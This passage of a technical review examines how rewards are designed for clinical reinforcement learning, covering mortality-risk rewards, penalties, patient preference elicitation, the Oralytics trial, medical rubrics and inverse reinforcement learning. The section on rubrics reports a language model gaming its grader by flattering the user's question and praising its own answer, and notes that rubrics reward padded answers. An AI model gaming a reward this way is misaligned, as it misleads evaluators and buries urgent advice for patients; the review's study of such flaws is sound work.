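They chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly small range. This choice also determines which improvements are rewarded most. Cutting a patient's risk of death from 50% to 40% earns 0.41 points, whereas cutting it from 2% to 1% earns 0.70, even though the first change would save ten lives in a hundred such patients and the second only one.

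This reward is a potential difference, with Φ equal to minus the log-odds, but it isn't added to a survival reward. Without discounting, the total is the predicted log-odds at the start minus the predicted log-odds at the end. Setting the final potential to zero would give every policy the same total and leave the program with nothing to learn. Lowering the predicted risk is therefore the goal itself. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they couldn't reliably evaluate policies on mortality.

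Errors in the predictor then carry over into the reward. The researchers' network was right 73.1% of the time on test data. It would be unfair to compare this with the 88% accuracy of predicting survival for everyone in a cohort where 12% of patients died, because the network was trained on equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors. In any case, accuracy is the wrong test, because the reward depends on whether predicted risk moves correctly when treatment changes, and a model can sort patients well without getting that right.

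In hospital records, patients on vasopressors die more often, largely because doctors give the drugs to sicker people. A predictor that uses the dose or a SOFA score that rises with it may therefore estimate a higher risk of death once the drug is started, even if the drug does no harm. The reward would then penalize starting it. The predictor is also trained on patients who went on to receive usual care, so its risk estimates may not hold under a new policy. Some harms also appear too late for an intermediate reward to capture. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that short-term changes in a patient's measurements wouldn't reveal the long-term cardiovascular side effects of vasopressors.

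Lu and colleagues also tested whether the log-odds reward leads to the same treatment as a longer-term goal. They kept the learning method but replaced the reward with rewards based on one-year survival and SOFA at the end of the stay. The policies trained on these long-term rewards gave high doses of fluid more often and varied more across training runs with different random starting points. One would expect this variation if distant rewards are harder to learn from, so the difference in dosing doesn't come only from the difference in goals.

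As printed, one of their long-term rewards can also rank some deaths above the best possible survival. Patients who survive a year receive ln(1 + (24 − final SOFA)/C), and the rest receive ln(1 + the fraction of the year they lived). The researchers varied C to change the balance between survival and organ failure. At C = 100, a one-year survivor who left with a SOFA of 0 scores 0.22, and a patient who died on day 100 scores 0.24. If the researchers used this formula, we can learn little about long-term goals from the results at C = 100.

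The 2018 sepsis study *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* penalised the log-odds of death at each step, rather than the change in log-odds. It trained the predictor on a separate subset of patients, a sensible precaution against rewarding a program for outcomes the predictor has memorised. Changes would add up to the difference between the last log-odds and the first, but levels accumulate with every step. At a predicted risk of 80%, each step subtracts 1.39 points, so a patient at that risk who dies after two steps receives a smaller total penalty than one who survives for five. The program planned a fixed five steps ahead, which limits this problem, but with episodes of varying length, the total could favour an early death.

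Predicted risk works better as an addition to a survival reward than as a replacement for it. It can be added as a potential, which means that each step's reward includes the discounted change in a score based on predicted risk. If that score is set to zero at the end of the episode, the best policy stays the same even when the predictor is bad. *medR* also uses potentials in its automated reward designs.

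### Penalties and prohibitions

A penalty discourages a forbidden action but doesn't prevent it, because other rewards can outweigh the penalty. If the brain-injury reward also deducted 10 points for a blood-pressure range that doctors had ruled out, the program would still choose that range whenever it estimated a survival gain of more than ten percentage points, ignoring discounting. Estimates are least reliable for treatments that doctors rarely give, so the program could choose the forbidden range because of an estimation error.

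Raising the penalty for a forbidden action helps if the action always triggers it immediately and the penalty exceeds the most that the other reward terms could add up to. Penalties for harmful outcomes are weaker, since a 100-point penalty for an event with a 2% chance of happening deducts only 2 points on average. Putting the penalty inside a potential function would remove the deterrent, because the program would get the points back later.

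A prohibition removes a treatment from the options before the program compares rewards. In the deep-learning part of their program, Peng and colleagues set a treatment's probability to zero, whatever its estimated value, if clinicians had chosen it less than 1% of the time in the 300 most similar recorded states. This rule blocks rare treatments, which are not always the dangerous ones. It can't stop a program from overusing a dose that clinicians sometimes give, and the deep-learning part recommended the maximum dose of both drugs 3.8 times as often as clinicians did.

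Zhao describes an intermediate option, in which the program maximises reward while keeping the expected amount of some harm below a limit. Zhao notes that this limit may be too weak when violations are rare but severe, because the average can stay low while a few patients are seriously harmed. The program should be prohibited from giving a drug to which the patient has a life-threatening allergy, but a penalty is suitable for a side effect that doctors would accept for a large enough benefit, provided someone can justify the penalty's size.

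### When the goal changes

Designers can check by hand whether an intermediate reward is only a learning aid. They can imagine two patients who start in the same state but follow different courses of illness, then add up each patient's discounted intermediate rewards, including any correction at the end. Under potential-based shaping, the two totals always match. If they differ, the reward favours one course over the other for reasons separate from the final outcome.

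When the totals match, the designers don't have to show that SOFA or lactate matters for its own sake, but they still have to defend the final outcome and show that the intermediate rewards help the program learn. The theorem concerns the best possible policy, but a program learning from a few thousand records may learn a different one, which a misleading potential could make worse. Bahrpeyma describes the standard practice of training on the combined reward and judging the result on the original reward alone.

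When the totals differ, the intermediate terms are part of the goal. Zhang and colleagues would have to explain why a lower SOFA score after three days deserves points beyond those the reward already gives for survival. A lower score might predict less disability among survivors, but establishing that would require follow-up data.

Intermediate measures need stronger justification when the reward includes no final outcome. A reward for HIV treatment, from the same group as the 2018 sepsis study, combines viral load, immune cell counts and the number of viral mutations. Bringing the virus below the detectable level adds a 5-point bonus and each mutation subtracts 0.2, so the bonus offsets 25 mutations. The group weighted viral load more heavily than the other two measures because it is often an earlier sign that treatment is failing. That is a good reason to watch it closely, but it doesn't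 establish how much viral load matters to the patient's later health. Drug regulators have to settle a similar question before they accept a measurement as a surrogate endpoint.

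## Asking clinicians and patients what outcomes are worth

Hospital records can't show whether a day on a ventilator should count for half a percentage point of survival or for three. Economists and psychologists have developed several expert elicitation methods for getting people's judgments on this, but the same person's answers can yield quite different weights depending on how researchers ask.

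### Dividing up points

Direct weighting is the easiest method to run. Each respondent divides 100 points among a list of outcomes by importance. The researchers average the points for each outcome across respondents and use the averages as weights.

Ratings of importance mean little, though, unless people know how much each outcome could change. Suppose a doctor gives survival 80 points and time on the ventilator 20. If she was picturing a ten-percentage-point gain in survival and 20 fewer ventilator days, each percentage point gets 8 points and each day gets 1, so avoiding a day on the ventilator is worth 0.125 percentage points of survival. If she was picturing the same survival gain but only 5 fewer days, each day gets 4 points and is worth 0.5 percentage points.

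In a variant called *swing weighting*, researchers state the range of each outcome and ask how much moving from its worst value to its best would be worth. People still tend to adjust their points too little when the ranges change. They also spread points fairly evenly over the listed outcomes, so an outcome that the researchers split into two lines usually gets more total weight.

### Trading years and risking death

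Health economists more often ask people what they would give up for better health. Two classic methods place a state of health, such as needing daily help with washing and dressing after leaving intensive care, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

In a *time trade-off*, the respondent chooses between ten years in a given health state and a shorter life in full health. The interviewer changes the length of the shorter life until the respondent finds the two options equally good. If that happens at seven years, the state is worth 7/10, or 0.7.

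In a *standard gamble*, the respondent chooses between living in a given health state and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills the patient at once. Full health is valued at 1 and death at 0. If the respondent finds the two options equally good when p is 0.85, the state is worth (0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × 0), or 0.85.

The standard gamble and the time trade-off often give different values for the same person and health state, because each method also picks up attitudes unrelated to that state. Most people dislike gambling with their lives, so they demand good odds, which tends to raise standard gamble values. In a time trade-off, people give up the last years of their lives, and those who care less about the distant future do so more easily, which lowers the value. Others refuse to give up any time, so a mild problem gets the same value as full health.

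Gaps of this size can change what a program recommends. The AI Clinician's scale assigns −100 to death and +100 to survival, so a state worth v scores −100 + 200v. For example, a program might have to choose between treatment A, which saves 60% of patients, all of whom recover fully, and treatment B, which saves 72%, all of whom need daily help.

| Points for a survivor who needs daily help | Treatment A | Treatment B |
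|---|---|---|
| +100 (survival is all that counts) | 20 | 44 |
| +70 (standard gamble, 0.85) | 20 | 22.4 |
| +40 (time trade-off, 0.7) | 20 | 0.8 |

The program would choose A with the time trade-off value and B with either of the others.

Rubin, Buehler and Halpern (2016), in *States Worse Than Death Among Hospitalized Patients With Serious Illnesses*, asked 180 patients to rate several health states on a simple scale. About two-thirds rated depending on a breathing machine to live as equal to death or worse. The AI Clinician's reward would be +100 for a patient alive in that state at day 90.

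People living with a disability generally rate their lives more highly than people who only imagine having it. Patients before an illness and survivors after it may therefore disagree in good faith about what the same outcome is worth, and researchers have to decide whose answers to use when setting the reward.

### Choosing between treatments

A *discrete choice experiment* is closer to an actual decision. Each respondent makes about a dozen choices, each between two hypothetical treatments described by the same few attributes. Researchers then fit a model to the choices of several hundred people. In the model, each attribute raises or lowers a treatment's score, and a higher score makes the treatment more likely to be chosen.

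Suppose the fitted weights are 0.20 for each percentage point of survival and −0.05 for each ventilator day. Avoiding one ventilator day is worth 0.05/0.20, or 0.25 percentage points of survival. The model would predict that respondents split evenly between a treatment with 80% survival and 12 ventilator days and one with 78% survival and 4 days, because the first treatment's two extra points of survival add 0.4 and its eight extra days subtract 0.4.

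This output is almost exactly what a composite reward needs, and respondents never have to assign numerical values themselves. But their choices are hypothetical, and many respondents simplify the task by considering only one attribute. Wording also affects what they choose. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. More people chose surgery when the researchers described the results as chances of living instead of chances of dying, and the wording swayed doctors as well as patients. Researchers who design these surveys also choose the attributes, and any outcome they leave out gets no weight.

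### Comparing patient histories

Reinforcement learning researchers often use a related method. A clinician sees two patient histories, with the measurements and treatments at each step, and says which went better. The usual way to turn the answers into a reward is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

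R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards of the two histories. If the totals are equal, a clinician has a 50% probability of choosing either history. The probability of choosing the history with the higher total is 73% if the totals differ by 1, and 95% if they differ by 3. The researchers search for the reward function that makes the clinicians' actual choices most probable.

The formula can also be used to calculate the reward gap from clinicians' preferences. If a share p of clinicians prefers A, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose 80% prefer a history with four fewer ventilator days, all else being equal. The gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, or 0.35 per day. If 98% prefer a history in which the patient survived to an otherwise similar one in which the patient died, that gap is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. Avoiding a ventilator day would then be worth 0.35/3.89, or about nine percentage points of survival.

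Hardly any clinician would endorse that rate. The model infers a larger difference in value between two outcomes when more people agree on which is better, and almost everyone agrees both that living is better than dying and that fewer ventilator days are better than more. If 99.9% had preferred the survivor, a day would be worth five points, and if everyone had, survival would be infinitely valuable. Showing clinicians pairs in which the outcomes conflict would fix this, because they would have to give up some chance of survival to save ventilator days.

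*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses such conflicts to narrow down the weights of a linear reward. Each answer rules out every set of weights that would have produced the opposite choice. If a doctor accepts five extra ventilator days for one more percentage point of survival, avoiding a day is worth less than 0.2 points to her. If she refuses five extra days for half a point, avoiding a day is worth more than 0.1. The result is a range of weights, which reflects the remaining uncertainty better than a single set would, but one careless reply can permanently exclude the right weights.

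Clinicians may also be judging the care rather than the outcome. A clinician might compare two six-hour extracts, one of a very sick patient who is improving and one of a fairly healthy patient who is getting worse. If the reward counts only survival, both extracts earn zero because neither patient has died or gone home, and the formula predicts that doctors will pick each equally often. Most would surely pick the patient who is improving. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) examines an alternative in which the score is the reward during the extract, plus the value of the patient's state at the end, minus its value at the start. This score fits a doctor who is rating the care. Researchers who assume the wrong kind of judgement will learn the wrong reward, even from sensible answers.

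A weighted sum may also be the wrong form for the reward. Some doctors would compare two histories on tumour control and consider side effects only if the tumour results were close. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) learns such ordered priorities, with a single reward as a special case. Its cancer experiments used simulated preferences, so they test whether the method recovers priorities but don't provide evidence that doctors have them.

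### Oralytics and the cost of a message

Few clinical reinforcement learning projects have documented their reward as fully as Oralytics, a phone app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Participants get an electric toothbrush with sensors, and twice a day the program decides whether to send them a message. Unlike an offline system, it keeps learning from participants while the trial is running.

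Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the reward. They chose the health outcome with the dental and behavioural scientists on the team:

brushing quality = min(seconds of brushing − seconds of excessive pressure, 180)

The cap is meant to stop the program from encouraging over-brushing. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, so people can still earn full points for up to a minute of extra brushing. The team wanted the reward to include how evenly people brushed the four quarters of the mouth, but left this out because the toothbrush recorded it in only about 82% of sessions in pilot data. As a result, someone who brushes only their front teeth for two minutes gets the same score as someone who spends that time brushing their whole mouth.

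The program is a *contextual bandit*, a simple type of reinforcement learning that looks only at the next reward, as if the discount factor were zero. Trella and colleagues chose it because they expected too little data, and too noisy, for anything more ambitious. Such a program has no reason to hold back a message today to keep a person responsive next week. The team therefore subtracted a cost from brushing quality whenever the program sent a message:

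- ξ₁ points if the person had recently averaged more than 111 seconds of brushing quality and had received messages at more than half of recent opportunities
- a further ξ₂ points if the person had received messages at more than 80% of recent opportunities, however well they brushed

"Recent" means the past week, with later sessions counting for more. Experts on the team set the three thresholds. The 111 seconds is the median brushing time from an earlier study of 32 people, after the team capped session times at 120 seconds.

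The team then tuned ξ₁ and ξ₂ by simulation. They built artificial users from another study's brushing records, ran trials with 72 of them, and measured total brushing quality for the average user and the user at the 25th percentile. They repeated this with mild, moderate and severe message fatigue. A penalty of zero did worst every time, and they provisionally chose 100 points for each term.

Under these weights, a message that triggers only the first penalty has to add more than 100 seconds of brushing to be worthwhile. But someone who already averages 111 seconds can gain at most 69 on average before reaching the cap, so the penalty effectively rules out such messages for these people.

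The simulation is weaker evidence for the cost term than it seems. Neither of the earlier studies had sent any messages, so the team had to make assumptions about how much messages help and how quickly people tire of them. Simulated users became less responsive exactly when they crossed the thresholds in the cost term, so the term was bound to look useful. The simulation can't show whether real people tire differently, for example after three messages in a row or only when a message arrives at work.

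The team used experts mainly to answer factual questions, such as when people stop responding. The penalty represents the brushing that fatigue will later prevent, and the team judges the program on brushing alone. If messages irritated everybody but never reduced brushing, they would count as harmless. To give irritation a separate weight, the researchers would have to ask participants, perhaps through an experiment where they choose between more messages with healthier gums and fewer messages with more fillings.

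### What happened when Oralytics ran

The first trial enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024, and each took part for 70 days. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses 72 of them, because an engineering fault spoiled the data for the other seven.

The article examines whether the program had really learned when messages help. For each of 16 situations, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times with messages that had no effect in that situation, then checked whether the real program's estimates stood out from the simulated ones. The program had apparently learned that messages help in the evening when someone has been brushing for about 28 seconds, has received few messages and hasn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that they don't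 help in the morning when someone brushes for about 100 seconds, has received more messages and has opened the app. A third pattern looked just as convincing on a graph but was probably due to chance. The article doesn't cover the trial's primary analyses, which are left to separate work.

The trial was a poor test of the cost term. For three-quarters of the decisions, the person had received messages at no more than about 45% of recent opportunities. If the trial kept the 2022 thresholds, the cost was zero for all of those decisions. The program also kept the probability of sending a message between 20% and 80%, so a recent rate above 80% could occur only by chance.

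The app timed its messages by the brushing times that participants gave when they enrolled. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,808 half-days in which a participant from the first trial both received a message and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant had already brushed when the message arrived. Participants' answers to a simple question about their own habits were often wrong or soon out of date, so answers about the value of hypothetical health states are probably even less reliable.

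The wrong times could also have distorted the reward. *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the morning score as the quality of the first brushing after the morning decision point, which falls shortly before the person's stated time. Someone who got up early and brushed before the decision point could therefore score zero for the morning.

A randomised trial is now comparing Oralytics with ordinary instruction and standard feedback. Its registry record on Tundra Space, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, lists a target of 230 participants and a completion date of September 2027. In this trial the program predicts when each person will brush and schedules messages before then. Among the first 20 people to finish, 58.8% of the scheduled times came within three hours before a brushing session,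 compared with 48.8% of the times people had stated. But Gullapalli and colleagues report that the program now sends each message with a fixed probability of 0.5. If so, the brushing reward and its cost term no longer affect whether a message is sent, and the trial can't show whether the experts set them well.

### Rubrics as rewards for medical language models

Physicians have also written rubrics for scoring language models' answers to health questions. Each rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain or avoid, with points for each item. The best-known collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025 (Arora, Wei and colleagues, *HealthBench*). It has 5,000 conversations and drew on 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025).

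The physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A second language model checks which criteria the answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose a rubric scores answers to someone with crushing chest pain. An answer earns 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 4 for explaining the warning signs, 3 for asking about other illnesses and 3 for plain language. It loses 7 for suggesting a relative's heart tablets. An answer that does all five things scores (20 − 7)/20, or 65%, while one that says only "call an ambulance now" scores 50%. The dangerous answer beats the safe one, even though each point value looks sensible on its own, because points for thoroughness can outweigh the penalty for an error, just as small hourly rewards can offset the penalty for a death.

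Arora and colleagues checked the grading on 34 criteria that groups of physicians had agreed were important. The grading model matched physicians' judgements about as well as physicians matched one another, and did better than the average physician in five of seven themes. Its overall agreement score was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.5. Since physicians matched one another about as well, they also disagree fairly often about whether an answer meets a criterion. The comparison didn't measure whether they would agree on the value judgement of giving a criterion 10 points instead of 5.

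Rubric scores, which HealthBench uses for testing, can also serve as a terminal reward for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical questions with rubrics that another language model had written from reference answers. They weighted each criterion by its label: 1.0 for essential, 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional. Four optional items therefore outweigh one essential item. Training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to roughly 30%, in relative terms, over training on a single overall rating. Showing the grader the whole list and letting it choose one overall score worked at least as well as using the fixed weights, which suggests that the weights contributed little.

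HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so the result has limited criterion validity. It shows that training on one set of rubrics improves scores on another, better set, but neither set measures patients' health. Testing rubrics that models write is now its own research topic, and *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) addresses it.

Models learn to exploit rubrics. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, found that a general-purpose model they trained began to open with praise for the user's question and to comment on how good its own answer was, both of which the grader rewarded. The researchers added a rubric that penalised these habits, but this approach works only for tricks that somebody has noticed. Medical rubrics can also encourage long answers. A longer answer has more chances to meet positive criteria and loses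 points only if it meets a negative one, so a model can raise its score by mentioning everything. A frightened patient may then have to read several paragraphs before finding the advice to call an ambulance.

### Disagreement and averages

These methods usually average people's answers, but those people often disagree. Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001) studied views on warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes but causes bleeding. They asked patients at risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and physicians who treat it. *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* reports that patients would accept an average of 17.4 extra serious bleeds per 100 people for the drug's protection, while physicians would accept only 10.3. Patients also required fewer prevented strokes to justify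 the drug, 1.8 per 100 people compared with 2.5 for physicians.

A policy trained with the physicians' weights would withhold warfarin from some patients who would want it. Physicians may give more weight to bleeds because they feel responsible for a bleed caused by a drug they prescribed in a way that they don't for a stroke, but that doesn't make their weights a good guide to what patients want. Who should have the authority to set the weights is a separate question, and researchers who ask only doctors have in effect given that authority to doctors.

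Patients also differed widely. Their answers about bleeding had a mean of 17.4 and a standard deviation of 7.1. Suppose that half of all patients would give up 0.1 percentage points of survival to avoid a ventilator day and the other half would give up 2, for an average of 1.05. A program with that weight would choose a treatment that avoids five ventilator days but lowers survival by three points, because five days at that weight equal 5.25 points. Half the patients would give up 10 points to avoid those days, but the other half would give up only half a point, and the treatment lowers their survival by six times that.

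The Bradley-Terry model can hide disagreement. If half the respondents strongly prefer aggressive treatment near the end of life and half strongly prefer comfort, the fitted reward gap between the two options is ln(0.5/0.5), which is zero. The choice would then make no difference to the learned reward, even though every respondent had a strong preference.

### Leaving the weights open

Researchers can avoid averaging by not choosing weights. In *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012) worked out the best schizophrenia treatment for every possible weighting of symptoms, weight gain and quality of life. They used data from CATIE, an 18-month trial that randomly assigned patients to antipsychotic drugs in two main phases.

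With two outcomes, the method needs only one number, w, to set both weights. For example, symptom relief could get weight w and avoiding weight gain 1 − w, with both outcomes scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Drug | Symptom relief | Avoiding weight gain | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 30 + 40w |
| B | 55 | 60 | 60 − 5w |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Drugs A and B tie when 30 + 40w = 60 − 5w, which gives w = 2/3. A is best when w is higher and B when it is lower. C is never best, so the doctor can drop it without asking the patient. The patient then only has to decide whether a point of symptom relief matters more than twice as much as a point on the weight scale.

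Earlier decisions are harder because the value of a first drug depends on which drug would follow it, and that choice also depends on w. The method therefore works backwards, starting by recording which drug is best over each range of weights in the last phase. The value of reaching that phase is then made up of straight-line pieces, one for each range, which the method adds to the scores for the previous phase. With three outcomes, the ranges become regions of a triangle, and a doctor and patient could use a picture of the triangle as a decision aid.

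The method still depends on which outcomes the researchers chose and how they scaled them. It also assumes that a patient's preferences form a weighted sum and stay the same throughout treatment, as *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) points out. Someone who has just gained 15 kilograms may care about weight far more than they expected. The same survey describes a later version that doesn't assume patients will always choose by the same weights. *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (2012), which also used CATIE data, instead recommends a set of treatments when the outcomes conflict.

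These approaches suit a choice between a few drugs at a clinic visit, but not a program that adjusts a vasopressor every hour for an unconscious patient. In that case, someone has to set the weights beforehand or a relative has to answer for the patient. Many patients who can answer will find a triangle of weightings no easier than a standard gamble.

*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023) presents a method meant to spare patients from having to weight outcomes themselves. The method estimates each patient's hidden weights from their answers to questions and their later satisfaction with treatment, then recommends the treatment that best fits those estimates. In simulations modelled on the first phase of CATIE, with about 200 patients, it estimated the weights more accurately and chose better treatments than the alternatives. However, the simulated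 patients' answers followed the statistical model that the method assumes, and real patients' answers may not.

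## Inferring the reward from clinicians' decisions and notes

Hospital records show what clinicians chose for real patients, whereas surveys record what people say they would choose in imagined cases. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the clinicians' choices to estimate what they were aiming for. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and searches for the best policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the inverse problem, which is to find a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

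### From decisions to a reward

Researchers first collect the patient states in the records and the treatment that clinicians chose in each. They then have to assume something about how choices relate to goals. One common assumption is that clinicians aren't perfect but choose better treatments more often:

P(treatment a) = exp(β × Q(a)) / (the sum of exp(β × Q) over all treatments)

Q(a) is the total future reward that clinicians can expect after treatment a, and β measures how consistently they choose the treatment with the highest Q. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose that treatment. The last step is to search for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. With only two treatments, this model of choice is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to treatments instead of patient histories.

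Suppose that in one group of patients a vasopressor raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points and cuts the chance of low blood pressure by 40 points. Doctors start it 80% of the time. If β is 1, the gap in Q is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so

0.02 × (weight on survival) + 0.40 × (weight on avoiding low blood pressure) = 1.39

A weight of 69 on survival and none on blood pressure fits this equation, but so does a weight of 3.5 on blood pressure and none on survival. To choose between these and other possible weights, researchers need a second group of patients for whom the trade-off is different. If the drug raises survival by 1 percentage point in that group, has the same effect on blood pressure, and doctors start it 75% of the time, the weights are about 29 on survival and 2 on blood pressure. These weights imply that doctors value avoiding low blood pressure as much as an increase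 in survival of about seven percentage points.

This answer depends on the drug's effect. If the drug actually raises survival by 3 points in the first group, the same choices imply an exchange rate of 17 percentage points. The calculation should strictly use the effects the doctors believed in at the time. The method can't distinguish a doctor who overestimates a drug from one who cares more about what the drug achieves.

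### Many rewards fit the same decisions

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal, including the clinicians' policy. That reward is consistent with any set of records. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives.

The formula above also rules out the zero reward. Under a zero reward, it predicts that doctors use each of the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations 4% of the time, which is very different from real records. But many different rewards can still produce the same choices under this formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by two kinds of change.

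Two kinds of change to a reward function can't be detected from clinicians' choices. One is potential-based shaping, which adds points that cancel out by the end of the stay. The other moves reward between the possible results of a treatment while keeping the average the same. Suppose a drug cures half the patients who get it. A reward of one point per cure and a reward of half a point per dose have the same average value, so they explain the same choices. But in a hospital where the drug cures 80% of patients, a dose is worth 0.8 points under the first reward and still 0.5 under the second.

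*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proves that observed behaviour does not determine the reward in situations it never leads to. However, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that data from decision-makers who discount the future differently, or whose actions have different effects, can determine the reward up to a constant. In medicine, this would mean comparing hospitals where treatments work differently but clinicians have the same goals, and it would be hard to check that the goals are the same.

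According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers commonly add assumptions until only one reward fits the observed decisions. The inferred reward then depends partly on those assumptions. If researchers require the reward to be a weighted sum of SOFA and lactate, they will get weights for SOFA and lactate even if the doctors based their decisions on something else.

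### Two earlier attempts in intensive care

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used records of 14,012 sepsis patients to search for weights on clinical indicators. They first identified the two measurements most important to mortality, the oxygen pressure in the blood and prothrombin time (how long blood takes to clot). They then built seven rewards from these and from indicators in sepsis guidelines, such as SOFA, lactate and mean arterial pressure, and let a program adjust the weights.

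The best policy, whose reward combined blood pressure, lactate, oxygen and clotting, had an estimated mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for the clinicians. With only blood pressure and lactate in the reward, estimated mortality was 17.2%, worse than the clinicians'. The researchers chose the indicators themselves, and their choice changed the estimate by almost six percentage points. The estimates also come from a curve relating value estimates to deaths, as in the brain-injury study.

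It is doubtful that the weights represent clinicians' goals at all. Yu and Huang say they updated them with inverse reinforcement learning, but the loss function in their paper measures the gap between two of the program's own value estimates. It contains no comparison with clinicians' choices, and a reward of zero everywhere could reduce it to zero.

An earlier study, *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021), did compare its program's choices with clinicians'. The researchers reasoned that doctors choose a treatment for the effects they expect. Using 9,404 intensive-care stays of patients with low blood pressure, they first trained a model to predict each patient's measurements two hours ahead under different doses of fluids and vasopressors. They reweighted the records to correct for sicker patients getting more treatment. This correction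 works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

They then trained two further models against each other. One chose treatments, and the other tried to tell its choices and their predicted results from those of real clinicians. The second model contained the reward, which they updated until the two sets were hard to tell apart. The reward was additive, meaning that each measurement has its own curve and the program sums them:

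reward = f₁(blood pressure) + f₂(lactate) + f₃(potassium) + …

A doctor can plot and inspect each curve. For comparison, Chang and colleagues fitted a linear reward, in which every curve is a straight line. A straight line can't represent a healthy middle range, such as a body temperature between 36 and 38 degrees.

| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure | Rises above 65 and falls above 100, in line with the normal range | Rises slightly |
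| Lactate | Drops above 2, as it should | Rises |
| Level of consciousness | Rises as patients become more alert | Falls |
| Potassium | Roughly follows the normal range, with a sharp drop for high values | Rises |
| Systolic blood pressure | Low at low pressures, but still high near 200 | Falls as pressure rises |
| Oxygen pressure in the blood | Drops just above 100, but is wrongly high below 80 | Rises |

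The additive reward looks much more sensible than the linear one, which implied that doctors treating low blood pressure wanted systolic pressure to be lower. But policies trained with the two rewards matched clinicians' choices equally often, about 75% of the time, so the match rate did not reveal the problem with the linear reward.

Most of the match with clinicians' decisions didn't come from the reward. During training, Chang and colleagues also pushed the policy towards copying the clinicians. Without that push, the additive version's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. They warn that copying alone can produce good accuracy, and argue that experts should be able to inspect the reward.

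The comparison with guidelines is a better check, but it is still a form of face validity. Chang and colleagues treat agreement with a guideline as evidence for the method and attribute implausible results, such as the high reward for a systolic pressure of 200, to artefacts of the model. They may well be right about the artefacts, but without the guidelines they would have struggled to tell which parts of the curves to believe. The method is therefore least useful where medicine has no agreed target. Clinicians also learn from guidelines, so a curve that matches a guideline may show only that clinicians follow it.

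In a simulation with a known reward, the additive what-if method recovered the reward's curves more accurately than a version that used only patients' current condition. But the simulated doctors followed the best possible policy and the method was given the simulator's true treatment effects, and neither condition holds with real clinicians.

### What else decisions reflect

Clinicians' decisions depend on much besides their goals. A unit may rarely take patients off ventilators at night because few staff on duty could reinsert a tube. If the records don't include staffing, a program may infer that clinicians value an extra night on the ventilator. A doctor who fears being sued may order a scan she expects to be useless, and the program may infer that the scan has value for the patient. If everyone in a hospital starts with a litre of fluid out of habit, because they were taught to, the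 best-fitting reward will favour that litre.

Unequal treatment is the most troubling case. If doctors are slower to treat pain in one group of patients, a reward that can depend on group membership or a correlated variable can fit the records by giving pain relief less value in that group. A policy trained on this reward would continue the inequality, and the reward would appear to justify it.

Adding staffing levels or local protocols to the patient's state helps when researchers have measured them, but this isn't possible for clinicians' shared beliefs and habits, which medical records don't record separately.

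If clinicians already choose almost perfectly, a program that maximises the reward inferred from their decisions has little to improve. It can do better where they make random mistakes, because these don't consistently favour any treatment and tend to average out. But when clinicians consistently make the same mistake, the method infers a reward that favours it.

Researchers could give more weight to decisions by clinicians whose patients do better. This would discount habits that harm patients, provided the comparison accounts for how sick each clinician's patients are. But someone has to decide what "better" means. If it means survival at 90 days, researchers could put that in the reward directly, though clinicians' decisions might still supply useful detail about the steps before that outcome.

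### Scoring patients' stays from discharge summaries

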